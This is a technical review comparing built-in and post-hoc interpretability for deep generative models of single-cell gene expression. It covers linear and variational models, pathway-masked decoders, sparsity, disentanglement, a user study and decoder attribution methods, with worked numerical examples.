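# Built-in and post-hoc interpretability for deep generative models: freedom of model choice and the risk of explaining noise

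## Deep generative models and what it means to interpret one

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the distribution of its training data and can produce new samples from it. For example, a network trained on measurements of cells can produce plausible measurements of cells that never existed. Biologists are usually less interested in these samples than in what the network learned in order to produce them, such as which genes rise and fall together. That knowledge is spread across network weights that people can't interpret directly. To extract it, an analyst can constrain the network before training so that its parts have a readable meaning, which is called model-based, or built-in, interpretability. Alternatively, the analyst can train any network and extract information from it afterwards, which is called post-hoc interpretability.

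### A table of cells and genes

Single-cell RNA sequencing is a good running example. The technique counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell of a sample, and a high count means roughly that the cell is using the gene. The result is a table of whole-number counts with one row per cell and one column per gene. In *Interpretable generative deep learning*, Treppner, Binder and Hess (2022) worked with a table of 7,480 blood cells by 2,000 genes, or about 15 million counts. Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* that such tables are noisy and full of zeros because the number of molecules fluctuates and the procedure misses some of them.

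A much shorter description may still be enough, because genes do not vary independently. According to *A hybrid gene selection approach to create the S1500+ targeted gene sets*, cells regulate many of the roughly 20,000 human genes in coordinated groups. *Tradict enables accurate prediction of eukaryotic transcriptional states from 100 marker genes* gives more direct evidence. Its method predicts the levels of all the other genes from 100 measured ones, and the paper uses more than 23,000 public data sets to show that the predictions are accurate. The result shows how redundant the table is, though it relies on 100 measured genes rather than ten hidden variables.

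A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model infers to summarise variation in many observed ones. The number needed for a cell table is not settled. scVI, a widely used generative model for these data, has ten by default. The common analysis libraries keep 50 dimensions, which Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues call a rule of thumb. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also cite a method that estimates how many dimensions stand out from counting noise and finds between 10 and 300, depending on the data set.

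### The linear case

The simplest generative model with latent variables is probabilistic principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a table varies most; Tipping and Bishop, in *Probabilistic principal component analysis* (1999), turned it into a model that could have produced the table:

$$x = Wz + \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

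Here $x$ is the list of gene measurements for one cell, usually log-transformed because the model assumes bell-shaped noise; $z$ is the cell's short list of latent variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1; $\mu$ is the average cell; and $\varepsilon$ is noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every gene. The matrix $W$ has a row for each gene and a column for each latent variable. Its entries, called loadings, measure how strongly each gene depends on each latent variable.

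As a made-up example, consider a model with one latent variable and $\sigma^2 = 1$, in which CD79A and CD79B, two genes active in B cells (a type of immune cell), have loadings of 2 and 1, respectively. A cell that sits one unit higher on the latent variable has, on average, two more units of CD79A and one more of CD79B. The covariance of the two genes is 2 × 1 = 2, and all of it comes from the latent variable, because the noise is independent between genes. In general, the model's covariance matrix is $WW^\top + \sigma^2 I$.

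Inference goes from a cell's measurements back to its latent value. For a cell 3 units above average on CD79A and 1 above on CD79B, Bayes' rule gives a latent value of (2×3 + 1×1) / (2² + 1² + 1) ≈ 1.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. This requires no approximation because every distribution in the model has an exact formula, which is why *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) calls the model rare.

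So an analyst can read the loadings directly from $W$, but they are not unique. Rotating the latent variables changes the loadings and leaves $WW^\top$ unchanged, so every rotation fits the data equally well, and Tipping and Bishop pick one for convenience. The best-fitting $\sigma^2$ is the average variance in the directions the analyst chose to discard, so "noise" in this model means whatever is left over after the largest directions of variation. A large technical disturbance that affects many genes together would go into $W$.

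### The variational autoencoder

Biological relationships are often nonlinear. Treppner and colleagues give the example of a circuit in which two genes have an effect only while a third is active, which no weighted sum of the three can express. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which keeps the latent variables of the linear model but replaces the matrix with a neural network.

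1. The encoder, a neural network with weights $\phi$, takes the cell's measurements $x$ and outputs a mean $m_k$ and a standard deviation $s_k$ for each latent variable $k$. Together these define a bell-shaped distribution $q_\phi(z \mid x)$ over the places where the cell might lie.
2. The algorithm draws one point from that distribution by computing $z_k = m_k + s_k \epsilon_k$, with $\epsilon_k$ a standard random number. Writing the draw in this form lets the training signal pass back through it to the encoder.
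3. The decoder, a second network with weights $\theta$, takes $z$ and outputs the parameters of a distribution $p_\theta(x \mid z)$ over gene measurements. For counts, scVI uses a negative binomial distribution, which allows more spread than simple counting noise would produce.
4. The algorithm scores the result and adjusts both sets of weights to raise the score.

The score is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi; x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

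The first term is the reconstruction term. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over draws of $z$ from the encoder's distribution, and the term is large when the decoder assigns high probability to the measurements that went in. In the second term, $p(z)$ is the prior, the distribution that latent variables should follow before anyone has seen data, usually a standard normal as in the linear model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero when they coincide. For the normal distributions used here it equals

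$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \big(m_k^2 + s_k^2 - 1 - \ln s_k^2\big).$$

If an encoder places a cell at 2 on some latent variable, with standard deviation 0.5, the objective subtracts a penalty of about 2.3. Using the latent variable this way raises the total score only if it increases the log-probability of the cell's measurements by more than 2.3. The objective does not depend on whether the variation that produces this increase is biological.

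The model is trained on this objective because the probability of the data itself, $p_\theta(x)$, is an average over every possible $z$ and can't be computed exactly with a neural network inside it. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that $\log p_\theta(x)$ equals $\mathcal{L}$ plus the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of $z$ given $x$. That divergence is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}$ is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The bound gets closer to the log-likelihood as the encoder improves.

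Probabilistic PCA is strictly a special case of the VAE. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved that a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder has its optimum exactly where probabilistic PCA does. They also studied posterior collapse, in which a VAE ignores some of its latent variables and the encoder's distribution for them falls back to the prior. They showed that in the linear case the likelihood alone produces this problem, which many researchers had attributed to the KL term. When the assumed noise variance is too large, the model can get stuck treating real directions of variation as noise.

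A non-linear decoder has no loadings, the fixed numbers that describe each latent variable's effect on each gene. In the linear model, increasing a latent variable by one unit has the same effect on CD79A in every cell. In a VAE, the effect depends on where the cell already lies in the latent space. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues likewise write that non-linearity makes VAEs powerful but their individual latent dimensions hard to interpret. One remedy is to keep the non-linear encoder and make only the decoder linear.

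In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network turns random noise into samples while a second learns to distinguish those samples from real data, and neither computes a likelihood. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far, and generates text by sampling one piece at a time.

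### Scoring a generative model

Analysts can choose the best-performing generative model by several measures. Held-out likelihood is the probability the model assigns to data it did not see in training; for a VAE, analysts usually use a lower bound on this value. Reconstruction error is the difference between a cell's measurements and the decoder's output for that cell. Sample quality is how realistic the generated data look. To assess it, *Enhancing scientific discoveries in molecular biology with deep generative models* (Lopez, Gayoso and Yosef, 2020) describes posterior predictive checks, in which the analyst generates duplicates of real cells and compares the two sets on summary statistics, such as how much each gene varies relative to its mean. The paper also suggests testing the model against outside knowledge, for example by checking whether cells of the same known type lie together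 in the latent space.

Held-out likelihood is a strong check against overfitting. Tipping and Bishop fitted several models to a small data set of 38 virus samples with 18 variables each and used bootstrap resampling to estimate the prediction error, measured as the negative log-likelihood per sample (lower is better). A model with a single shared variance and no latent variables scored 18.6. Two latent variables reduced the error to 14.8, but a third raised it to 15.6. A model free to fit every covariance separately, with 171 parameters, scored 3,193.5. They said they wanted predictive power and had mostly not used the model to explain anything.

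These measures can disagree, so calling a model "the best-performing" means little without naming the measure. Lopez and colleagues note that GANs produce much clearer images than VAEs, but that this may come with a greater tendency to memorise the training set. Likelihood-based checks may not be defined for a GAN, and it is hard to judge how realistic a sample is when it is not an image.

### What an interpreter wants to know

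Treppner and colleagues identify two relations that make a model's latent variables interpretable. The first links latent variables to observed ones, such as the genes that go with a given latent variable. Someone developing a drug needs to know these genes because a drug acts on particular genes or their products, not on a coordinate in a latent space. Using a VAE with a linear decoder on their blood-cell table, they found that CD79A and CD79B load on the latent variable that separates B cells from the rest, and that NKG7 and GNLY load on one that separates natural killer cells, another type of immune cell.

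The other relation links latent variables to external traits, such as disease, treatment or age. Ideally each trait would have its own latent variables, because if a trait is spread thinly over all of them, no single variable can be labelled with it. Even a correct association can mislead. *A metric for evaluating biological information in gene sets* points out that genes on the Y chromosome form a group that varies with sex. Such a group can separate the samples in a study for reasons unrelated to the study's question. If most of the patients were men and most of the healthy volunteers women, a latent variable for Y-chromosome genes would look like a signature of the disease.

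### Two places where an interpretation can fail

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard vocabulary for judging interpretations, which consists of three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the data. The paper mainly covers prediction tasks, where this is usually measured by test-set accuracy; for a generative model, the scores above are used instead. Descriptive accuracy is the degree to which an interpretation "objectively captures the relationships learned by machine learning models". An interpretation can have high descriptive accuracy and still be false about cells, if the model learned something false about them. An interpretation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they chose, so a doctor and a statistician may need different accounts of the same model.

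The same framework divides methods into model-based and post-hoc. A model-based method restricts the form of the model, for instance by forcing most parameters to zero or by making effects additive. This makes the model easy to describe but leaves fewer models to choose from, which can lower predictive accuracy. A post-hoc method, such as a score for how much each gene contributes to a latent variable, is applied to a model that is already trained. The model's predictive accuracy is therefore fixed, and the method affects only the accuracy of the description. Murdoch and colleagues prefer a model-based method when it reaches reasonable predictive accuracy and relevance.

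An interpretation can fail because the model is wrong about the data or because the explanation is wrong about the model. Murdoch and colleagues mention an image classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves, which post-hoc analysis showed was detecting snow. In that case, the explanation correctly described a bad model. An incorrect explanation is harder to catch, because noticing the error requires independent knowledge of what the model has learned. Murdoch and colleagues complain that researchers often rely on hand-picked examples that seem reasonable. They consider it a better test to generate data from a known process, train a model until it generalises almost perfectly, and check whether the interpretation recovers the process.

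One of their examples fits neither failure neatly. A model of pneumonia deaths, trained on 14,199 patients and built so that researchers could inspect the effect of each variable, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. The researchers read the model correctly, and the pattern was real in the data, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients aggressively and the treatment worked. But the relationship was dangerous as a guide to who needs a hospital bed. The problem came from how the data were produced, so fitting or describing them more accurately would not have removed it. Differences between batches of cells processed on different days can enter a gene table in much the same way.

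### The trade-off as Treppner, Binder and Hess put it

Treppner and colleagues conclude their 2022 review by comparing built-in and post-hoc interpretability for generative models of gene expression, making one claim in favour of post-hoc methods and one against.

The argument for post-hoc methods is flexibility, since an analyst can use whichever model performs best and interpret it afterwards. Model-based methods are tied to a particular class of model and often reduce performance. The review's own results give some evidence of this reduction, as synthetic cells from the linearly decoded VAE separated the cell types slightly less well than those from the unrestricted one. But the argument holds only if a better score means that the model captures more of what the biologist wants to learn, and if the post-hoc method describes that model faithfully.

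They write that the risk with post-hoc methods is that "the model, due to uncontrollable noise, focuses on artifacts", which get in the way of learning anything useful and so spoil the interpretation. They support this with a citation and do not test it. The argument is also odd, because the noise enters during training, before any post-hoc method is applied, and a model with built-in interpretability trains on the same noisy table. The risk counts against post-hoc methods in particular only if the constraints that make a model readable also keep out some of the noise, or at least make it easier to spot.

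## Interpretability built into the model

Most built-in methods for gene expression constrain the decoder, because the decoder connects the latent variables to the genes. Some replace the whole decoder network with a matrix, and others remove selected connections from the decoder. Disentanglement methods change the training objective and leave the network as it is.

### A linear decoder

Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders*, gave scVI a linear decoder and named the result LDVAE, for linearly decoded variational autoencoder. For cells from a single batch, and without the optional extra zeros, scVI generates the count $y_{ng}$ of gene $g$ in cell $n$ like this:

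$$
\begin{aligned}
z_n &\sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad s_n \sim \mathrm{LogNormal}(s_\mu, s_\sigma^2),\\
\mu_n &= \mathrm{softmax}(f_W(z_n)),\\
v_{ng} &\sim \mathrm{Gamma}(\theta_g, \mu_{ng}), \qquad y_{ng} \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(v_{ng}\, s_n).
\end{aligned}
$$

Each cell has latent variables $z_n$ and a depth $s_n$, which reflects how many molecules the procedure captured in that cell. The neural network $f_W$ turns the latent variables into one number per gene. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by their total, giving positive shares that add up to 1. The gamma and Poisson draws together produce scVI's negative binomial counts, and $\theta_g$ sets the extra spread in each gene's counts.

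LDVAE replaces the third formula with

$$\mu_n = z_n W^\top,$$

where $W$ is a matrix of loadings, as in probabilistic PCA. An analyst can sort a column to see which genes go with that latent variable.

Taken literally, the formula would allow negative expression. However, Zhao, Lalchand and colleagues (2024) explain in the baseline models appendix of *Scalable Amortized GPLVMs for Single Cell Transcriptomics Data* that LDVAE keeps the softmax, so the map from latent variables to genes is not fully linear. A loading therefore describes a change in ratios. If one gene has a loading of 0.7 on a latent variable and another has 0, raising that variable by one unit doubles the ratio of the first gene to the second, since $e^{0.7} \approx 2$. Each gene's share also depends on the loadings of all the other genes, because the shares must add up to 1. LDVAE usually also includes batch normalisation,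 a layer that rescales each gene's linear output. This layer lowered the reconstruction error in Svensson and colleagues' tests, but Zhao and colleagues object that it makes the mapping harder to interpret. An analyst has to apply the rescaling to $W$ before comparing loadings between genes.

Svensson and colleagues also tried a variant with a logistic-normal distribution for the latent variables, which forces them to be positive and add up to 1. Each cell then becomes a mixture of archetypal cell types, and the expression of a gene with a negative weight can only fall as its latent variable rises. This makes it easier to assign cells that use a particular gene program to a particular latent variable. However, the reconstruction error was higher than with normally distributed latent variables.

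The main test used 125,775 cells from 411 mouse embryos at the stage when the first tissue layers form. The unrestricted VAE reconstructed the data better than all four versions of LDVAE. In a 20-dimensional LDVAE, two of the latent variables together separated three cell types labelled in the original study. One follows Pou5f1 and Tdgf1, genes important in the epiblast, the tissue that gives rise to the embryo itself. The other follows the Hbb genes, which encode part of the haemoglobin in red blood cells. These matches agree with known biology, although the text discusses only two of the 20 latent variables. The method also scales well. Training on a second data set of 1,949,131 cells took less than an hour on a consumer graphics card.

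Svensson and colleagues claim "interpretability without sacrificing much accuracy" in their abstract. They plot the loss in reconstruction but give no number for it in the main text, and they do not say how large a loss would matter to a biologist. *LDVAE*, the model's documentation page in the scvi-tools software library, is more cautious, listing a lower capacity than scVI and a weaker ability to integrate data with complex batch effects. The second limitation follows from the design. Batches have their own columns in $W$, so a batch can only shift each gene's value by a fixed amount before the softmax, and the model can't represent a batch effect that is stronger in B cells than in natural killer cells.

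The encoder in LDVAE remains a non-linear network. $W$ shows which genes a latent variable raises, but not why the encoder placed a particular cell at 2 instead of 0 on that variable. In probabilistic PCA, by contrast, an analyst can see how much each gene contributed to a cell's latent value.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that LDVAE is close to GLM-PCA, an older factor model for counts that fits each cell's latent values directly and trains no encoder. LDVAE therefore uses a deep network only for inference. Its model of how the data arise is nearly the same as GLM-PCA's, and it cannot represent the circuit in which two genes work only while a third is active.

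### Decoders wired to known pathways

A column of loadings is a list of genes that someone still has to interpret, usually with an enrichment test, which checks whether the top genes overlap with a known pathway more than expected by chance. That test is a post-hoc step. Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues (2021) avoid it in *VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity* by assigning a pathway to every latent variable before training.

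VEGA does this with a mask, a table of ones and zeros with a row for each gene and a column for each pathway. In this made-up example, four of the genes are real and two are placeholders:

| Gene | Interferon signalling | B-cell receptor signalling |
|---|---|---|
| ISG15 | 1 | 0 |
| IFIT1 | 1 | 0 |
| CD79A | 0 | 1 |
| CD79B | 0 | 1 |
| Gene X | 1 | 1 |
| Gene Y | 0 | 0 |

The decoder computes $(M \odot W)z$, where $M$ is the mask and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The mask keeps only six of the twelve possible weights. If ISG15 has a weight of 1.5 in the first column, raising the interferon variable by one unit raises ISG15 by 1.5 and doesn't change CD79A. Gene X responds to both variables. The mask removes both of Gene Y's weights, so the model would predict the same value for it in every cell.

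To cover genes like Y, VEGA adds latent variables that connect to every gene. These variables also capture variation that the pathways do not explain, but they are no easier to name than those of LDVAE. Seninge and colleagues write that adding them improves training considerably. They recommend 16 or fewer, because with more, the named variables lose information to the unnamed ones.

All weights in VEGA are zero or positive, so that a higher value of a latent variable always means a more active pathway. A pathway's weights therefore cannot properly represent a gene whose expression falls when the pathway becomes active. Overlapping gene lists can also hide the pathway that matters. If two pathways share most of their genes, the model may use only one of them, because the prior discourages correlated latent variables. Seninge and colleagues counter this with dropout, which switches off random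 latent variables during training so that the model keeps some redundancy between them.

They first applied VEGA to 18,868 blood cells, some of which had received interferon-β, an immune signalling protein. The latent variable for interferon signalling separated the treated cells from the rest, but this is a weak test because the variable was wired to interferon genes. A more informative check used cells from lab-grown brain tissue. There, the variable for cell division correlated with MKI67, a standard marker of dividing cells that was not in the variable's gene list ($R^2 = 0.64$). They also trained VEGA on one study of blood cells and used it to encode another. On average, 67% of the 50 most distinctive pathways for each cell type were the same in both studies.

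Seninge and colleagues tried the mask in the encoder, in the decoder and in both, and every version did slightly worse than the unrestricted VAE. They also name a limitation that more data would not fix. The model can never add a gene that is missing from a pathway's list, even though the databases are incomplete and a pathway may involve different genes in different tissues.

expiMap loosens the mask. Its inventors, Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues (2023), in *Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases*, let a latent variable use genes from outside its list but penalise the absolute size of those weights, so that only genes that help reconstruction stay in. A second penalty acts on each pathway as a whole and switches off those that contribute little. When new data arrive, the model can add latent variables with no list at all, and a further term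 keeps them independent of the existing ones.

To test these features, the team removed all B cells, the two main B-cell pathways and the general interferon pathways from the training data. They then added data with B cells and interferon-treated cells, and gave the model one new variable for B-cell receptor signalling and three unassigned ones. After training, one unassigned variable separated treated from untreated cells, and another separated out a family of immune cells that includes monocytes. The B-cell variable had 84 active genes, 66 of them from its list. Nine of the other 18 were B-cell markers missing from the list. The loosened mask is meant to allow such additions, but they also mean that the variable's name describes only part of its contents.

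expiMap is also a case in which built-in knowledge improved a result. Lotfollahi and colleagues mapped new blood samples onto a healthy reference, where untreated cells should mix with healthy ones. For this mixing expiMap scored 0.68 on average and scVI 0.47. The team attribute the gap to the interferon pathways in the model. When they removed the five pathways that best separated treated from untreated cells and retrained, the model mixed treated cells in with untreated ones. So the advantage depended on having the right pathways for this experiment, and it concerns the alignment of data sets, which is a different measure from reconstruction.

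Other designs put the pathways in a different part of the model. pmVAE, as Lotfollahi and colleagues describe it, trains a separate VAE for each pathway and connects them through a shared objective. An analyst can tell which pathway a latent variable belongs to, but the variable affects each gene through that pathway's own network. scETM maps latent variables to topics and topics to genes, much as a topic model describes a document as a mixture of themes.

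### Decoders that learn to be sparse

A decoder can be made sparse with gene lists, but training can also determine which connections to drop. In the oi-VAE, from *Interpretable VAEs for nonlinear group factor analysis* (2018), the analyst groups the observed variables without having to know what influences each group. Each group $g$ has a matrix $W^{(g)}$ between the latent variables and that group's part of the decoder. A prior on these matrices favours columns that are entirely zero. When column $j$ of $W^{(g)}$ is zero, latent variable $j$ has no influence on group $g$.

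Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, apply the same idea to single variables. Their sparse VAE generates gene $j$ in cell $i$ as

$$x_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}\big((f_\theta(w_j \odot z_i))_j,\ \sigma_j^2\big).$$

The vector $w_j$ has one entry for each latent variable and works as a selector. If $w_{jk}$ is zero, latent variable $k$ cannot affect gene $j$. Otherwise, it passes through to $f_\theta$, an ordinary non-linear decoder. The prior on each entry combines a narrow distribution around zero with a wide one, so most entries end up negligible and a few can be large. Every cell uses the same selectors, which makes sense for genes but would not for photographs, where a given pixel shows something different in every picture.

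A small simulation by Moran and colleagues shows what this reveals. They generated 1,000 samples with seven variables from two correlated latent variables, using the functions

$$\big(z_1,\ 2z_1,\ 3z_1^2,\ 4z_2,\ 5z_2,\ 6\sin z_2,\ 7z_1z_2\big)$$

plus noise. They then fitted a VAE and a sparse VAE, both with five latent variables instead of two. The sparse VAE set the selectors of the three surplus variables to zero and recovered the two real ones. The ordinary VAE recovered $z_2$ fairly well and missed $z_1$. From the selectors, an analyst could read that the third variable depends on $z_1$ alone and the seventh on both. That the third is U-shaped and the seventh a product remains hidden in $f_\theta$, and finding it out requires plotting the decoder's output.

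Moran and colleagues report that the sparse VAE predicted held-out movie ratings and text better than the models they compared it with, including the ordinary VAE. A constraint can thus improve the fit when it matches how the data arise, as it plausibly does for films that belong to a few genres each. They also prove that, under some further assumptions and with unlimited data, the model recovers the true latent variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each. The proof requires every latent variable to have at least two observed variables that depend on it alone and in the same way. The sparse VAE needs more computation than an ordinary VAE because each gene requires its own pass through the decoder, so a table of 2,000 genes takes 2,000 passes per training step instead of one.

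### Disentanglement

A representation is disentangled if each latent variable corresponds to one of the factors that generated the data, such as the size or the position of a shape in a picture. The best-known method is the β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. It multiplies the KL term of the VAE's objective by a number $\beta$, usually greater than 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

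The latent variables are independent under the prior, so a heavier penalty favours encoders that keep them independent. Ideally, each variable then follows a single factor, although independence alone doesn't guarantee this.

The penalty of 2.3 for placing a cell at 2 on a latent variable, with a standard deviation of 0.5, becomes 9.3 when $\beta = 4$, and the model gives up any detail that is worth less than that. In general, raising $\beta$ can never improve the best solution's reconstruction of the training data. Let $A_1$ and $B_1$ be the reconstruction and KL terms of the best solution for $\beta_1$, and $A_2$ and $B_2$ those for a larger $\beta_2$. Each solution is the best for its own $\beta$, so

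$$A_1 - \beta_1 B_1 \ge A_2 - \beta_1 B_2 \quad\text{and}\quad A_2 - \beta_2 B_2 \ge A_1 - \beta_2 B_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $B_1 \ge B_2$, and the first one then gives $A_1 \ge A_2$.

With a linear decoder and a fixed noise variance $\sigma^2$, multiplying the KL term by $\beta$ gives the same loadings as multiplying the assumed noise variance by $\beta$, so the model keeps a direction only if the data's variance along it exceeds $\beta\sigma^2$. For example, if $\sigma^2 = 1$ and the two directions with the most variance have variances of 10 and 3, the model keeps both at $\beta = 1$ but drops the second at $\beta = 4$. Raising $\beta$ removes weak noise, but it also removes the signal from a rare cell type if that signal contributes little variance.

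Disentanglement does not make any part of the decoder readable. To learn what a latent variable means, the analyst performs a latent traversal, changing that variable while holding the others fixed and looking at the output. This works well for images, but for cells the output is thousands of numbers. Lotfollahi and colleagues explain that they turned to gene lists because disentanglement had not produced latent spaces that were useful enough for their purpose.

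### Can people use the latent variables?

Researchers usually measure disentanglement by comparing latent variables with the true factors, which they know only for artificial data. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested people instead. Each participant saw a starting picture and a target, both generated by the same model, and tried to match the first to the target by moving sliders, one for each latent variable. Participants could skip a target after 30 or 45 seconds. Ross and colleagues reasoned that people who understood the latent variables would succeed more often and with less searching.

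They used two artificial data sets with five known factors each. dSprites consists of simple shapes that vary in form, size, rotation and position, and Sinelines consists of curves made by adding a straight line to a sine wave. For each they compared a plain autoencoder (a VAE without the prior or the random draws), a VAE, and a model built on the true factors. The third data set was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose true factors are unknown. For MNIST they added InfoGAN, a GAN designed for disentanglement, and the β-TCVAE, which trains a VAE's latent variables to be statistically independent. They also trained a semi-supervised β-TCVAE that used digit labels to give the digit's identity its own control.

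The table gives their results for models with five latent variables. The disentanglement score, called DCI, is 1 when each latent variable tracks exactly one true factor. Reconstruction errors can be compared only within a data set.

| Data | Model | Held-out reconstruction error | Disentanglement score | Targets rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 6.5 | 0.14 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 8.1 | 0.40 | 51% |
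| dSprites | True factors | 8.9 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.6 | 0.21 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 3.3 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 0.0 | 1.00 | 83% |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 15.5 | – | 38% |
| MNIST | VAE | 16.2 | – | 40% |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | – | – | 51% |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | 25.4 | – | 62% |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE with digit labels | 20.8 | – | 73% |

On the artificial data, participants did better with representations that had higher disentanglement scores. The gap between the autoencoder and the true factors remains significant after a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests, but the VAE's lead over the autoencoder is less certain. However, participants rated the VAE's difficulty above 6 out of 7 on dSprites and about 4 on Sinelines, even though it scored 0.40 on both data sets. A likely reason, from a participant who thought aloud during a pilot,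 is that two of the dSprites sliders moved the shape diagonally, which mixes the horizontal and vertical positions.

How researchers test people also strongly affects the results. Ross and colleagues ran a more conventional task in which participants looked at example outputs and guessed whether a latent variable was low, medium or high. On Sinelines, people answered 81% of these questions correctly for the autoencoder and 65% for the model with the true factors. Participants had matched pictures by eye without working out what the variables meant. Some questions about the true factors were also nearly impossible, since a wave shifted by a full cycle looks the same as an unshifted one.

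For MNIST, the most important comparison is between the β-TCVAE and the ordinary VAE, because they differ only in the training objective. People rebuilt 62% of the targets with the β-TCVAE and 40% with the VAE, but with 15 participants per model, that gap is only about two standard errors. Reconstruction error rose from 16.2 with the VAE to 25.4 with the β-TCVAE. Making the latent variables independent therefore clearly worsened reconstruction on these images and probably helped people, though the benefit is less firmly established. The digit labels helped people more. In a think-aloud study on MNIST, all ten participants found the model with labels more comprehensible than the autoencoder and commented on being able to choose the digit. As with VEGA, much of that model's readability came from information that people had supplied.

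One objection is that a model with poor reconstructions can produce fewer different pictures, which makes a target easier to hit by luck. Ross and colleagues concede that this may play some part, but reply that the model with digit labels reconstructs better than the plain β-TCVAE and was still easier to use, and that the true-factor model for Sinelines reconstructs perfectly and was the easiest of its group. On MNIST, they also excluded participants who solved none of the seven targets. This left only 42% of participants for an autoencoder with ten latent variables, against 88% for the ten-variable model with digit labels, so the published figures probably make the autoencoder look easier to use than it was and understate the difference between the two models.

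The targets in this task come from the model itself, so we cannot tell from a high score whether a latent variable reflects structure or an artifact.

### Hundreds of readable parts

It isn't always clear whether a constrained model counts as interpretable. When Seninge and colleagues applied VEGA to blood cells, they used the Reactome database, which gave the model 674 latent variables. Each has a name, a gene list and a column of weights, and an analyst can check any one of them in a minute, but nobody can keep all 674 in mind at once. Ross and colleagues suspect that even 100 latent variables exceed working memory, unless the model is sparse enough that people need to consider only a few at a time. VEGA's sparsity helps an analyst interpret a single gene, which may belong to only a handful of pathways, but each cell still has a value for all 674 variables.

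Analysts can use a smaller set of pathways. *A systematic characterization of fibroblast subtypes and heterogeneity* used only 50 broad gene sets when applying VEGA to 157,984 fibroblasts, the cells that build connective tissue. expiMap shortens the list during training by penalizing whole pathways. Both approaches lose detail, and a broad set such as "inflammatory response" is less useful to a drug developer than a specific pathway.

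Seninge and colleagues kept all 674 variables and ranked them. To compare two groups of cells, such as treated and untreated, they drew many pairs with one cell from each group and sampled the cells' latent values from the encoder's distributions. They estimated the odds that a variable's value is higher in one group than in the other, and reported a pathway when these odds exceeded about 20 to 1. The shortlist that a biologist reads in practice comes from the non-linear encoder and a test that the analyst runs after training.

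## Interpretability added after training

Most post-hoc methods involve running a finished model to study it. With a model that generates cells, an analyst can change the latent values and record which genes change in the output, or generate thousands of synthetic cells and look for patterns in them. Since training is over, the main concern is descriptive accuracy.

### Attribution on a decoder

For a non-linear decoder, the closest equivalent to a loading is the gradient $\partial f_g / \partial z_k$, the rate at which the decoder's output for gene $g$ changes with latent variable $k$. Unlike a loading, it holds only near the cell where the analyst computed it.

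Consider a made-up decoder that outputs the following log expression for one gene:

$$f(z_1, z_2) = \min(4,\ 2z_1 + z_2).$$

The output rises with both latent variables up to a ceiling of 4. A cell at (1, 1) has an output of 3. A cell at (2, 1) has an output of 4, but would have 5 without the ceiling. The table lists the credit that five methods give to $z_1$ and $z_2$, with (0, 0) as the reference point for methods that need one.

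| Method | Cell at (1, 1) | Cell at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Resetting one variable to 0 | 2 and 1 | 3 and 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 and 1 | 3.2 and 0.8 |
| Shapley values | 2 and 1 | 3.5 and 0.5 |

All five agree below the ceiling. Above it, the gradient is zero because a small change in either variable has no effect, and multiplying the gradient by the variable's value still gives zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call this problem saturation and designed DeepLIFT to avoid it. DeepLIFT compares every unit in the network with its activation at a reference input and passes the difference back layer by layer, so that the contributions add up to the total change:

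$$\sum_k C_k = f(z) - f(r).$$

In the second cell, the sum $2z_1 + z_2$ rises from 0 to 5, but the ceiling limits the output to 4. DeepLIFT's basic rule therefore multiplies each contribution by four fifths, reducing 4 and 1 to 3.2 and 0.8.

A variable's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the variables could switch from their reference values to their actual ones. If $z_1$ switches first, it adds 4 and $z_2$ then adds nothing. If $z_2$ switches first, it adds 1 and $z_1$ adds the other 3. The averages are 3.5 for $z_1$ and 0.5 for $z_2$. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) places DeepLIFT in a family of methods that explain an output as a baseline plus one contribution per input, and Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values. Speed matters because exact Shapley values require $2^{10} = 1{,}024$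 decoder passes per cell for ten latent variables and more than a million for 20.

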